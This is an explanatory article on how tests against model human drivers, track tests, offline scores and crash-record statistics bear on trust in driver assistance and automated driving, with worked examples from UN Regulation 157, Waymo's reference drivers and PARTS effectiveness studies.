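# Trust in AI driver assistance: how tests against human drivers, crash records and explanations shape it

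## What driver assistance does, and what it means to trust it

Driver assistance, often abbreviated ADAS (advanced driver assistance systems), means functions in a car that warn, brake, steer or control speed while a human remains responsible for the driving. In the United States, 20 carmakers accounting for 99% of light vehicle sales pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard, and by 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its lighter vehicles. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 could steer and control their speed continuously under the driver's supervision, according to Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*.

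Carmakers and regulators often assume that drivers will trust an AI safety function once someone shows that it matches or beats a human driver, or once it can explain what it does. Whether they are right depends on three things that are easy to confuse: how well the system performs, how much people trust it, and what they then do behind the wheel.

### One short drive

Suppose a driver on a commute is looking at the radio when the car ahead stops in a side street. Radar, cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) detect the shrinking gap, a warning sounds, and pressure builds in the brakes so that they can slow the car harder. If the driver still does nothing, automatic emergency braking (AEB) stops the car or at least slows it before the impact. If someone later steps out between parked cars, pedestrian AEB has to do the same for a smaller and less predictable target.

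When the car drifts towards the lane line on the main road with no indicator on, lane departure warning shakes the steering wheel or beeps, and lane departure prevention nudges the car back with a little steering or light braking. On the motorway, the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a minimum distance to the car in front. The driver then switches on lane centring, which steers all the time, not only at the edge of the lane. With both running, the car has partial automation. Ford sells the combination as BlueCruise and Nissan sells it as ProPILOT Assist.

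*Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), distinguishes systems mainly by how long they act. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts for a moment and then returns full control to the driver, so it does not count as automation. Adaptive cruise control does part of the driving for as long as it is on. The engineering body SAE International grades this sustained assistance in six levels.

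| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human, with at most brief interventions | The human | AEB, lane departure prevention |
| 1 | The system does one of the two | The human | Adaptive cruise control alone |
| 2 | The system does both | The human | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring |
| 3 | The system, in certain conditions; the human takes over on request | The system | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
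| 4 | The system, within set places or conditions | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | None exists |

The levels describe who has which duty, not how well the system works, so a clumsy Level 2 system and a superb one have the same number. The commuter above moved from Level 0 to 1 to 2 and back within twenty minutes. The awkward step is between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 2 the driver may have nothing to do for long stretches but is still responsible for the car the whole time.

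Carmakers have to check that the driver is paying attention. Older systems checked for hands on the wheel. UN Regulation 171, which covers newer European approvals, requires the car to track the driver's eyes. Nkusi and colleagues built a monitor that followed current rules for their driving simulator. It warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty.

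### The parts that engineers train on data

Some of this is ordinary code, such as a rule that compares the gap ahead with the closing speed and brakes when the time left drops below a threshold. But the software must first detect an object to apply the rule to, and nobody has written rules that reliably tell a cyclist from a road sign in a camera image. Carmakers instead train neural networks to do this on large collections of example images. The software that estimates where a driver is looking works in much the same way. In some cars, the whole driving policy, which turns camera images into steering and speed, is trained too. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software, which despite its name needs a supervising driver, to this design in 2024.

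Training makes a system harder to test. An engineer can read a braking rule, find its threshold and try the car on either side of it. A trained network has no such rule to read, so testers have to put it in a situation to see what it does, and they can try only a small sample of situations. Good results carry over to other situations as far as those are similar, but it is hard to tell beforehand which differences will matter. Darkness mattered a lot for pedestrian AEB. Mueller reports that it worked by day and on lit roads but could miss people in the dark. IIHS added night tests in 2022, and newer cars have been doing better since. This is encouraging about how carmakers respond to tests, but less so about situations the tests still leave out. Retraining adds a further problem, because a software update can change the behaviour that last year's test measured.

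### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on the subject starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. For a driver, the two definitions mean nearly the same thing: a willingness to depend on the system when something is at stake.

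Lee and See insist that trust is an attitude, not a behaviour. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Reliance is the action, or what the driver does, such as leaving lane centring on, glancing at a phone, grabbing the wheel or switching the function off for good. Trustworthiness is a property of the car, and means how well the system actually performs where people use it.

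Whether drivers rely on a system depends on more than whether they trust it. Someone may trust adaptive cruise control and not bother with it on a two-mile trip, or doubt it and leave it on because the traffic is exhausting. Self-confidence has a particularly strong influence. Operators who are confident in themselves but not in the machine tend to stay in manual control, while those who trust the machine more than themselves tend to use it. Automation may not gain people's confidence just by matching human performance. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

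People can base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). The assumption about evidence and explanations relies on the first two, since crash rates and test scores provide information about performance, and explanations provide information about process. Lee and See doubt that this information is enough, because they think trust depends more on feeling than on calculation, and because people learn much of what they believe about a machine second-hand. For instance, false alarms make people slower to respond to warnings, but in one study a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were cancelled this effect.

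Lee and See also raise a trade-off that has become sharper with trained networks. High performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, so a simpler, less capable system might give better results overall if its users can tell when to depend on it. They leave this as a question for research, and it is still a fair question about a driving policy that no engineer can read line by line.

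Trust also varies between people and from one moment to the next. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 experiments and sorted this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which culture, age and gender influence. Situational trust depends on the task and the surroundings. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including from experience with it. For example, all three layers affect the trust of a driver who likes gadgets, is nervous in heavy rain and has had two false alarms this month.

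*How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a simulator experiment that clearly shows the situational layer of trust. Forty people drove a motorway route with Level 3 automation, once in sunshine and once in heavy rain. In the rainy drive, the car also swerved slightly and half their pay appeared to depend on how they drove. They reported less trust in this riskier drive, took over more often and watched the road more. A safety engineer would hope for roughly this response, but the design cannot show whether the rain, the swerves or the money caused it.

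### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do; more than that is over-trust, and less is distrust. Lee and See add two refinements that matter in cars, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A driver who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right time. A driver with high specificity relies on lane centring where the markings are fresh, stops when snow covers them, and does not conclude from smooth lane centring that the car will also brake for a pedestrian at night. A driver with only a general level of trust in the car cannot make these distinctions, even if that level is accurate on average.

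Bad calibration leads to two kinds of failure. One is misuse, by which Lee and See mean inadvertently relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. US crash investigators have linked misuse of partial driving automation to several fatal crashes.

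Disuse means turning down help that would have worked. It goes unreported because a crash that a disabled function would have prevented looks like any other crash. Mueller reports that in a check of more than 2,000 cars brought to six carmakers' dealerships in 2023, AEB was on in 93%. Among cars with a lane departure warning but no steering correction, the warning was on in only 57%. Annoyance may explain as much of that gap as distrust does. An earlier study found that drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if they vibrated than if they beeped.

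### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Several philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting driver assistance, an objection Dorsch and Deroy set out in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025). On this view, trusting someone, as opposed to relying on them, means expecting them to respond to moral reasons, bear you goodwill or take your interests as their own. A braking system does none of these things, so a driver can rely on it, but any trust belongs with the people who built it and put it on the road.

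One reply, which Dorsch and Deroy credit to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, is that humans are social animals who live in trusting relationships before they reflect on them, and machines are now part of that life. On this view, trust doesn't start with a check of someone's motives. Lee and See make the more modest claim that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, so a driver can be right or wrong about what a function is for. They add that trust in this sense can be measured consistently and helps to predict whether people use a machine.

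The objection is probably right about what trust between people involves, and it shows who should be held responsible for a failure. But it does little to weaken the psychological research, because a driver who looks away from the road for eight seconds has some attitude to the car, whether or not a philosopher would call it trust.

Dorsch and Deroy also tested whether it matters if AI is called "trustworthy" or "reliable". They gave 478 people online a text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about AI that assists a driver. The label did not change how far people blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident using it. The groups differed on two of eight questions about acceptance: people in the "trustworthy" group thought the technology would be easier to learn, and agreed more that it cares about our well-being. The result on learning is marginal (p = 0.048,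 and it was one of eight questions). The result on caring is stronger (p = 0.003), but the "trustworthy" text had said that such AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Nobody in the study drove, but calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" seems not to make customers more confident, and may give some of them a false idea of the car.

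### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use, of three kinds: questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals.

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust, and have between one and 40 items. Ebinger and colleagues asked "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeating a single question during the drive captures changes that a long questionnaire at the end would miss. The most cited long questionnaire, a twelve-item checklist from 2000, is less sensitive than some others and tends to produce favourable answers. Researchers most commonly write their own questions, which makes it hard to compare "high trust" across studies.

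Researchers also infer trust from behaviour, such as how often drivers take over, how long they look away from the road, and whether a function is on. Although these measures seem more solid, each has causes other than trust. A busy person may leave automation running because they have no attention to spare. In a car that tracks the driver's eyes, drivers sometimes glance at the road because of the alarm, not because they doubt the system. Response times are also hard to interpret. Researchers read a quick decision to follow a recommendation as trust, but a quick reaction to an emergency as a sign that the person had not trusted the machine much. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks well of it.

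So these measures of trust often give different results. Ebinger and colleagues list several driving studies in which people who reported more trust watched the road less, and others that found no such link. When a company announces that trust in its system has risen, it is worth asking which measure it used.

The rise in trust may not be good news. Lee and See tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". In *How Much Trust is Enough*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to questionnaire scores. They put the desirable range at "I trust it moderately" to "I mostly trust it", and treat "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. Their surveys concerned facial recognition and biometric payment, and they based the range on argument, not on evidence that people within it fared better. For cars, the right score must depend on the system. Near-complete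 trust might suit a Level 4 taxi but be dangerous in a Level 2 car on a city street. Judging whether drivers trust too much or too little therefore requires a measure of the system's capability as well as a trust score.

Calibrating trust depends on knowing what the system can do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only where there is a known and stable standard of correctness. They are concerned with open-ended decisions, such as medical or legal ones. Most of their criticism doesn't apply to emergency braking, because whether a lorry was in the way is a matter of fact. It applies more to partial automation in a city, where the right moment to yield is often a matter of judgement and each software update can change the capability that the driver has spent months learning.

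### Three comparisons with a human

Claims that a system is "better than a human driver" can rest on quite different comparisons.

One approach is to compare the function with an unaided human, for example by testing whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes sooner, or from a higher speed, than a person would. The result depends on which person is used for the comparison. In 2013, IIHS compared AEB with a driver who never brakes. It ran a Mercedes-Benz into the back of a stationary Chevrolet at 25 mph, and again at 12 mph, the speed that remained after the Mercedes's automatic braking had slowed it on a test track. The damage came to about $28,000 in the faster crash and $5,700 in the slower one.

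Another comparison is between a human with the function and a human alone. This is the comparison that matters for road deaths, and being better than a human is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing them. Suppose a driver fails to react in 1 emergency out of 100, and an AEB system misses half of all emergencies. The system would be a hopeless driver, but as a backup it halves the crashes, to 1 in 200 emergencies, provided that its misses are independent of the driver's. They may not be, since both do worse in the dark. And if the driver relaxes because the system is there, and now misses 2 in 100, the crash rate returns to 1 in 100. Lee and See note that a person and a machine together can outperform either one alone if the person's trust is appropriate. The crash records are consistent with this. AEB, which is purely a backup, has cut rear-end crashes, while IIHS found no crash reduction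 from adding partial automation to cars that already had crash avoidance functions.

The last comparison is between driverless cars and human drivers. IIHS researchers found that Waymo's robotaxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than humans in the same cities and years. This is the clearest of the three comparisons because no supervising driver affects the result. But it does not show how safe a Level 2 car is, because that depends partly on whether the person in the driver's seat is still watching the road.

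## How systems are tested against human drivers before sale

A car has no crash record before it goes on sale, so engineers have to compare it with human drivers on a test track or in a computer simulation. Staging the same near-collision for hundreds of volunteers would be slow, and doing it on a real road would be unethical. Engineers often use a reference driver model instead, a formula or simulation of how a competent human would react in a given traffic conflict. They run the system and the model through the same conflict and see which crashes.

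### The model human in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, published by UNECE (the UN's Economic Commission for Europe), covers Level 3 lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and watch the road on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Some requirements are concrete tasks, such as stopping behind a stationary vehicle or, at up to 60 km/h, avoiding a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in plain view. In conflicts that the regulation does not spell out, the system has to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation includes two driver models as guidance on what that means. As Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the models separate preventable conflicts, in which the system has to avoid a crash, from unpreventable ones.

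In the simpler model, the driver reacts after fixed delays and never steers. When a car in the next lane starts to move across, the model driver treats the movement as ordinary wandering as long as the car's centre stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its lane. Beyond that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down. If the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds, the driver brakes, and the braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

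### A cut-in, worked through

The regulation's own numbers show how a system can avoid a crash that this model human cannot. To stop closing on a slower car ahead, a vehicle needs a gap of

distance needed = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the closing speed, t is the time lost before full braking and a is the deceleration. For a cut-in, Regulation 157 in effect sets t at 0.35 seconds and a at 6 m/s² for the system. (The rule is written as a time to collision of v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, and multiplying by v turns it into a distance.) The gap counts from the moment when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane line.

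If the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car travelling at 64 km/h cuts in, the speed difference v is 10 m/s. The system needs 10 × 0.35 + 100/12, or about 11.8 m.

The model human brakes harder than the system but loses more time, roughly 1.45 seconds in all: 0.4, then 0.75, then about 0.3 while the braking builds up. Timing for the human starts when the other car leaves its wandering zone, which is earlier than for the system, whose timing starts when the car's tyre is over the line. If the other car is 1.8 m wide and began in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it moves 0.775 m sideways between those two moments. At a brisk 1.5 m/s sideways, this takes 0.52 seconds, so the human's t is 0.93 seconds and the distance needed is 9.3 + 6.6, or 15.9 m. If the gap is 14 m, the system stops closing with two metres to spare, while the model human hits the other car at a closing speed of about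 19 km/h.

| Sideways speed of the other car | Gap the model human needs | Gap the system needs under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 5.6 m | 11.8 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 13.3 m | 11.8 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 15.9 m | 11.8 m |

All of the system's advantage comes from reacting sooner, since the rule assumes it brakes more gently than the human. In a slow cut-in the advantage disappears, because the model human is already braking before the other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the line. A real system could also brake that early, as the 11.8 m is only the minimum the rule requires.

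### Whether the model brakes like a competent human

The regulation gives no source for these delays. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked them against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from a US study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each near-crash, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. They reconstructed each event and replaced the volunteer's braking with the response of each of the regulation's two models in turn.

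The fixed-delay model reacted too late. It braked in 34 of the events, at a median of 0.5 seconds after the real driver, and it crashed in three where the real drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, a condition in which the table above suggests trouble is likely. People react faster to a car that swerves across than to one that drifts, but the model's delays stay the same.

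The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and brakes gently at first, then harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s². It never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds before the real drivers did, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

A sample of near-crashes makes human drivers look better than they are, because it leaves out those who reacted too late and crashed. This probably matters little here, because the search that supplied the events found 685 cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. The sample is small, though, and two-thirds of its drivers were under 35.

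Both errors matter for approval. If the model human reacts too slowly, a system can match it and still crash where an attentive person would not. An over-cautious model brakes at another car's first harmless wobble, so it has already slowed down when the real cut-in comes a second or two later. Olleja and colleagues point out that such a model could class a crash as preventable when no careful human would have prevented it.

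### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo built NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a reference model of a human driver that doesn't use fixed response delays. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes the model. The simulated driver starts with an expectation, such as that an approaching car will stop at its red light, and drops it as surprising evidence builds up. Analysts mark when that evidence begins and ends in each kind of conflict. A statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers then gives the response time, which is shorter when the evidence arrives quickly.

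The simulated driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds, or brakes while swerving left or right. The simulator runs all three manoeuvres and keeps the one with the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no real human performs at this level, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

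Scanlon and colleagues tested Waymo's system against NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes. They collected police records of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes. The researchers then replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's system. In 16 simulated conflicts, somebody else did something unexpected and Waymo's car had to brake or swerve hard.

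| | Crashes avoided, of 16 | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's system | 12 (75%) | 93% |
| NIEON | 10 (62.5%) | 84% |

Waymo's system avoided two more crashes than the model of a human driver in 16 conflicts, which is weak evidence. The injury figures are somewhat stronger, because Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all 16. But Waymo built the human model, the simulator and the system being tested, so the result needs more outside checking than if they came from different organisations.

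Waymo now uses NIEON to help decide whether to launch. Kusano and colleagues describe a library of conflicts that the company draws from human crash data, its own test driving and expert judgement. Before Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in San Francisco, its engineers found that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common there as in suburban Chandler. They added scenes in which someone breaks out of a crowd and one in which someone jumps from the back of a delivery truck. The system has to do at least about as well as NIEON within each group of conflicts, but not in every conflict. Waymo (2022) reported that it did, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. The library has no weights for how often each conflict occurs, so a pass cannot be converted into a crash rate.

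### What the model human inherits

Until the moment of conflict, NIEON drives exactly as Waymo's car did, with the same speed, lane position and caution at junctions. Its own response begins at that point. This isolates the emergency response, which Scanlon and colleagues wanted to measure, but the comparison cannot show whether a good driver would have avoided the emergency.

This gap became important after a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped cars near a school, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph and hit her at under 6 mph. She had minor injuries. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. That impact would have had more than five times the energy, because energy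 rises with the square of speed.

The comparison may well be right, but NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating a different question. It opened the investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to determine whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) do not settle this. The car was under the 25 mph limit, but about 40 feet earlier it had been in a 15 mph zone. A driver who had chosen to pass the school at 12 mph could not have hit anyone at 14 mph. If the unnamed model works as NIEON does, it excludes that driver because it starts at the speed Waymo's car had chosen.

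Waymo has since moved to a model that can cover some of this. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) simulate a driver who keeps imagining how the next few seconds might go. The driver assumes that others will follow the rules of the road until evidence suggests otherwise, and makes a new plan once enough surprise builds up. Waymo (2026) calls its version the Reference Driver, or ReD, and says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

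This model also reproduces some human failures. In a driving simulator in Leeds, an oncoming car veered into the participant's lane. Most people avoided a crash when the car cut across sharply or only clipped the edge of the lane, but most crashed when it came straight at them, probably because they could not tell where it would go next. The model crashed in 82% of its runs when the car came straight at it, and in 52% when the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans. They had tuned the model on this scenario and on one with a braking car ahead, then kept the same settings for a third, in which a car fails to give way at a junction.

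ReD crashes where people crash, so it is a more realistic model of a human driver than NIEON, which always chooses the perfect manoeuvre. But Schumann and colleagues set out to match what drivers typically do, while Waymo presents ReD as a "careful and competent" driver. That is a higher standard, and matching typical behaviour does not show that ReD meets it. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can check whether it does.

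### Which human should set the standard

The average driver is a poor standard for a single trip, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A system that only matches the average would put a sober, attentive driver at greater risk. But the average is the right standard for the total number of deaths, because drunk and exhausted drivers are on the road too.

An attentive driver is a better standard for judging one event, because people can reasonably expect each other to be sober and watch the road. The standard is also demanding. NIEON, a model of such a driver, removed 84% of the serious injury risk in the conflicts Scanlon and colleagues studied. Some engineers instead use a driver who is skilled and experienced as well as attentive. A machine can look in all directions and never gets tired, so it seems odd to excuse a crash it could easily have avoided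 just because a human could not have avoided it. Regulation 157 already partly takes this approach. When another car cuts in quickly, the regulation requires more of the system than its fixed-delay human model could manage. But an expert standard could hold back systems that would already save lives.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads will be safer overall than without them. Combining these two standards seems sensible to me, because a system could lower total deaths while making mistakes that no careful driver would make, or drive carefully but still make the roads less safe by replacing safer trips.

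The phrase "competent and careful driver" is hard to turn into numbers. British courts have long used it to decide whether someone drove dangerously, but a court judges one event afterwards and never has to specify a reaction time, as an engineer must. Regulation 157 contains two models of this driver, and their median braking times in the near-crashes Olleja and colleagues studied differ by about 1.2 seconds. At the closing speed in the cut-in example, the vehicles get 12 m closer in that time, which is about the whole gap.

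None of this applies to partial automation (Level 2). Under UN Regulation 171, which covers it, the driver is expected to "permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance". The car has to let the driver override it, but it does not have to drive as well as a careful human, because a careful human is supposed to be watching it. A buyer who hears that regulators have approved a Level 2 car could easily assume that it had to meet that standard.

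### Track tests of automatic braking

For AEB, the pass mark is usually a speed, with no model human involved. How much a pass means depends on the test.

| | Test speed | Targets | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers' pledge, 2016 | 12 and 25 mph | Car | Slow by 10 mph in one test, or by 5 mph in both |
| Current IIHS tests | Higher than in the original test | Car, motorcycle, semitrailer (warning only), adult and child pedestrians | Warn and brake well enough for a grade from poor to good |
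| US federal rule, due in 2029 | Up to 62 mph | Vehicles, and pedestrians by day and in the dark | Avoid hitting another vehicle; detect pedestrians |

According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the 20 carmakers in the pledge have now fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. A car would meet the pledge's low standard if it approached a stationary car at 25 mph and slowed to 15 mph before hitting it. Even so, slowing by that much removes almost two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, which helps to explain how such modest systems could reduce real crashes.

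The federal rule is much harder to meet, mainly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At the 0.774 g used for the model human driver in Regulation 157, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 25 mph and about 50 m from 62 mph, not counting reaction time. The software therefore has to recognise an obstacle from much further away, with enough confidence to brake hard. In late November 2026 NHTSA announced that it wanted to move the deadline from 2029 to 2031.

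Driver assistance can perform poorly when carmakers have not had a particular test to design for. When IIHS (2026) put 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups through its passenger-car tests for the first time, seven got the lowest grade for avoiding other vehicles. Two of the seven had no automatic emergency braking, and several of the others neither warned nor slowed in most test runs toward the motorcycle target.

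In the pedestrian tests, several vehicles did worse with a child in daylight than with an adult at night, although someone who had seen only the night-time result would probably have expected the daylight test to be easier. Some vehicles also did worse at the slowest test speed than at faster ones. IIHS suspects that tall bonnets are partly to blame, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror. In some runs, the system detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as the vehicle got closer.

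AAA, the US motoring organisation, found a similar gap at junctions. It tested four cars from the 2026 model year, all with AEB designed to work at intersections. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four avoided a crash in the standard left-turn scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Carmakers may have tuned the systems to the standard scenarios, or the other turn may simply be harder. Four cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but the results show that a car can pass the standard intersection tests and still crash in a different turning scenario. They don't show whether an attentive human would have avoided the same turning vehicle, which a reference driver model could help to answer.

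### Scores on recorded driving

Long before a car reaches a test track, engineers score its neural networks on recorded driving. A perception score measures how many of the pedestrians, cars and signs in the recordings the network finds. An imitation score measures how closely the network's planned path matches what the human driver did next. Both take little effort to compute, so engineers can repeat them on millions of images after every change to the software, but neither measures crashes.

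A perception score usually counts mistakes without weighing their consequences. Suppose two networks each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrian images, so both score 99%. One network misses only single frames of people far off on the pavement, to whom the car would never have needed to react. The other's misses include twenty frames in a row of one person stepping off the kerb. At ten frames a second, it fails to detect that person for two seconds, longer than the whole cut-in in the earlier example. The vans that stopped detecting the child dummy at close range could also have scored well, since they had detected it in the earlier frames.

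Another weakness of imitation scores is that a recording does not respond to the network's steering. Suppose a network steers half a degree too far left at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Without a correction, the car would be 17 cm off course after one second and almost 90 cm off after five. In the recording this never happens, because the next frame shows the road from where the human driver was. The network is therefore marked down only slightly at each step and scores well overall. On a real road, the car would soon drift to a position that is rare in the network's training data from human drivers, and the network might fail to steer back.

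*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) compared driving networks' scores on recorded data with how the same networks drove in a simulator. Two networks with identical prediction error could drive very differently, but choosing better test data and a better error measure made the scores considerably more informative. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) concluded that forecasting a human driver's path and driving well are misaligned tasks that engineers should handle separately.

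More recently, Schumann and colleagues note that emergencies are often under-represented in the driving data that networks learn from, which makes it hard to learn human-like collision avoidance from data alone. The search behind Olleja and colleagues' study covered thousands of drivers, some recorded for up to three years, and found only 685 matching cut-in conflicts. Because such conflicts are so rare, a network could handle all of them badly with little effect on its average score.

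The same problem affected the two models of human drivers in Regulation 157, the Fuzzy Safety Model and the fixed-delay model. Mattas and colleagues had tested both on everyday motorway traffic. Those tests showed that the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to cars that never left their lane, but only tests on near-crashes showed that the fixed-delay model could crash where real people had not. Olleja and colleagues conclude that anyone validating such a model should use near-crashes and crashes as well as ordinary driving.

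A simulator that responds to the car's actions fixes the problem of the frozen recording, if the simulator is accurate. Before each driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 of the simulated conflicts on a track, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any errors overstate the risk. This check does not cover collisions between two real cars, which would be too dangerous to stage. Waymo can also compare its predictions with what happens on the road, where it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026.

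Simulating the software of a partially automated car can show how often the car would drift out of its lane or fail to brake. To predict crashes, the simulation would also have to include the driver, whose habits may change after a few months of using the system.

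## What crash records show about driver assistance

Crash records are a better guide than track tests to whether driver assistance prevents injuries, because they include ordinary drivers, such as tired commuters. But police reports cover only the cars that crashed, not the miles that other cars drove safely. If cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) appear in fewer reports, that may be because AEB works or because their owners drive less.

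### Estimating risk without mileage

Researchers get round this with quasi-induced exposure, which estimates a function's effect from crash records alone by using crashes the function cannot influence as the control group. For AEB, the relevant crashes are those in which the car rear-ends another vehicle, and the control crashes are those in which another vehicle rear-ends the car. Drivers can do little to avoid being rear-ended, so a group of cars should be rear-ended roughly in proportion to how much they are driven in traffic.

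Here is an example with invented counts:

| | Ran into the vehicle ahead (relevant) | Rear-ended (control) | Relevant crashes per control crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Cars without AEB | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

Other vehicles rear-ended the two groups equally often, which suggests that they drove about the same amount. But the cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead half as often:

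reduction = 1 − (100/200) ÷ (200/200) = 50%

If the equipped cars had driven twice as far, both their counts would have doubled, to 200 and 400, and the answer would still be 50%. The method is useful because it doesn't require mileage data.

The largest studies of this kind come from PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) combined carmakers' records of 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states and identified 2.1 million crash-involved vehicles relevant to at least one of the functions. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were rear-ended 364,432 times. For cars without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350.

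The formula gives a 58% reduction from these counts, but PARTS reports 49% because it adjusts for other differences between the two groups of cars and drivers, such as age. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) shows that drivers under 25 made up 24% of those who ran into the vehicle ahead, but 12% of those whose cars were rear-ended. Among rear-ended cars, 34% of those with a driver under 25 had AEB, compared with 45% of those with a driver of 75 or over. A raw comparison therefore counts some of the effect of having older drivers as an effect of AEB. PARTS adjusts for this with logistic regression, a statistical model that in effect compares drivers of similar age and sex, in similar vehicles, weather and light.

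### How the method can go wrong

The method assumes that the function does not affect the control crashes. If AEB stopped cars so abruptly that the drivers behind ran into them, the equipped cars would have more control crashes, and AEB would look better than it is. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the assumption with mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended cars with AEB about 6% less often than cars without it. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 1% to 10%, though another version of the analysis could not rule out zero. If the 6% is real, the method slightly understates AEB's benefit. In the invented example, the equipped cars' 200 control crashes would represent as much driving as 213 control crashes for the other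 cars, and the true reduction would be 53%.

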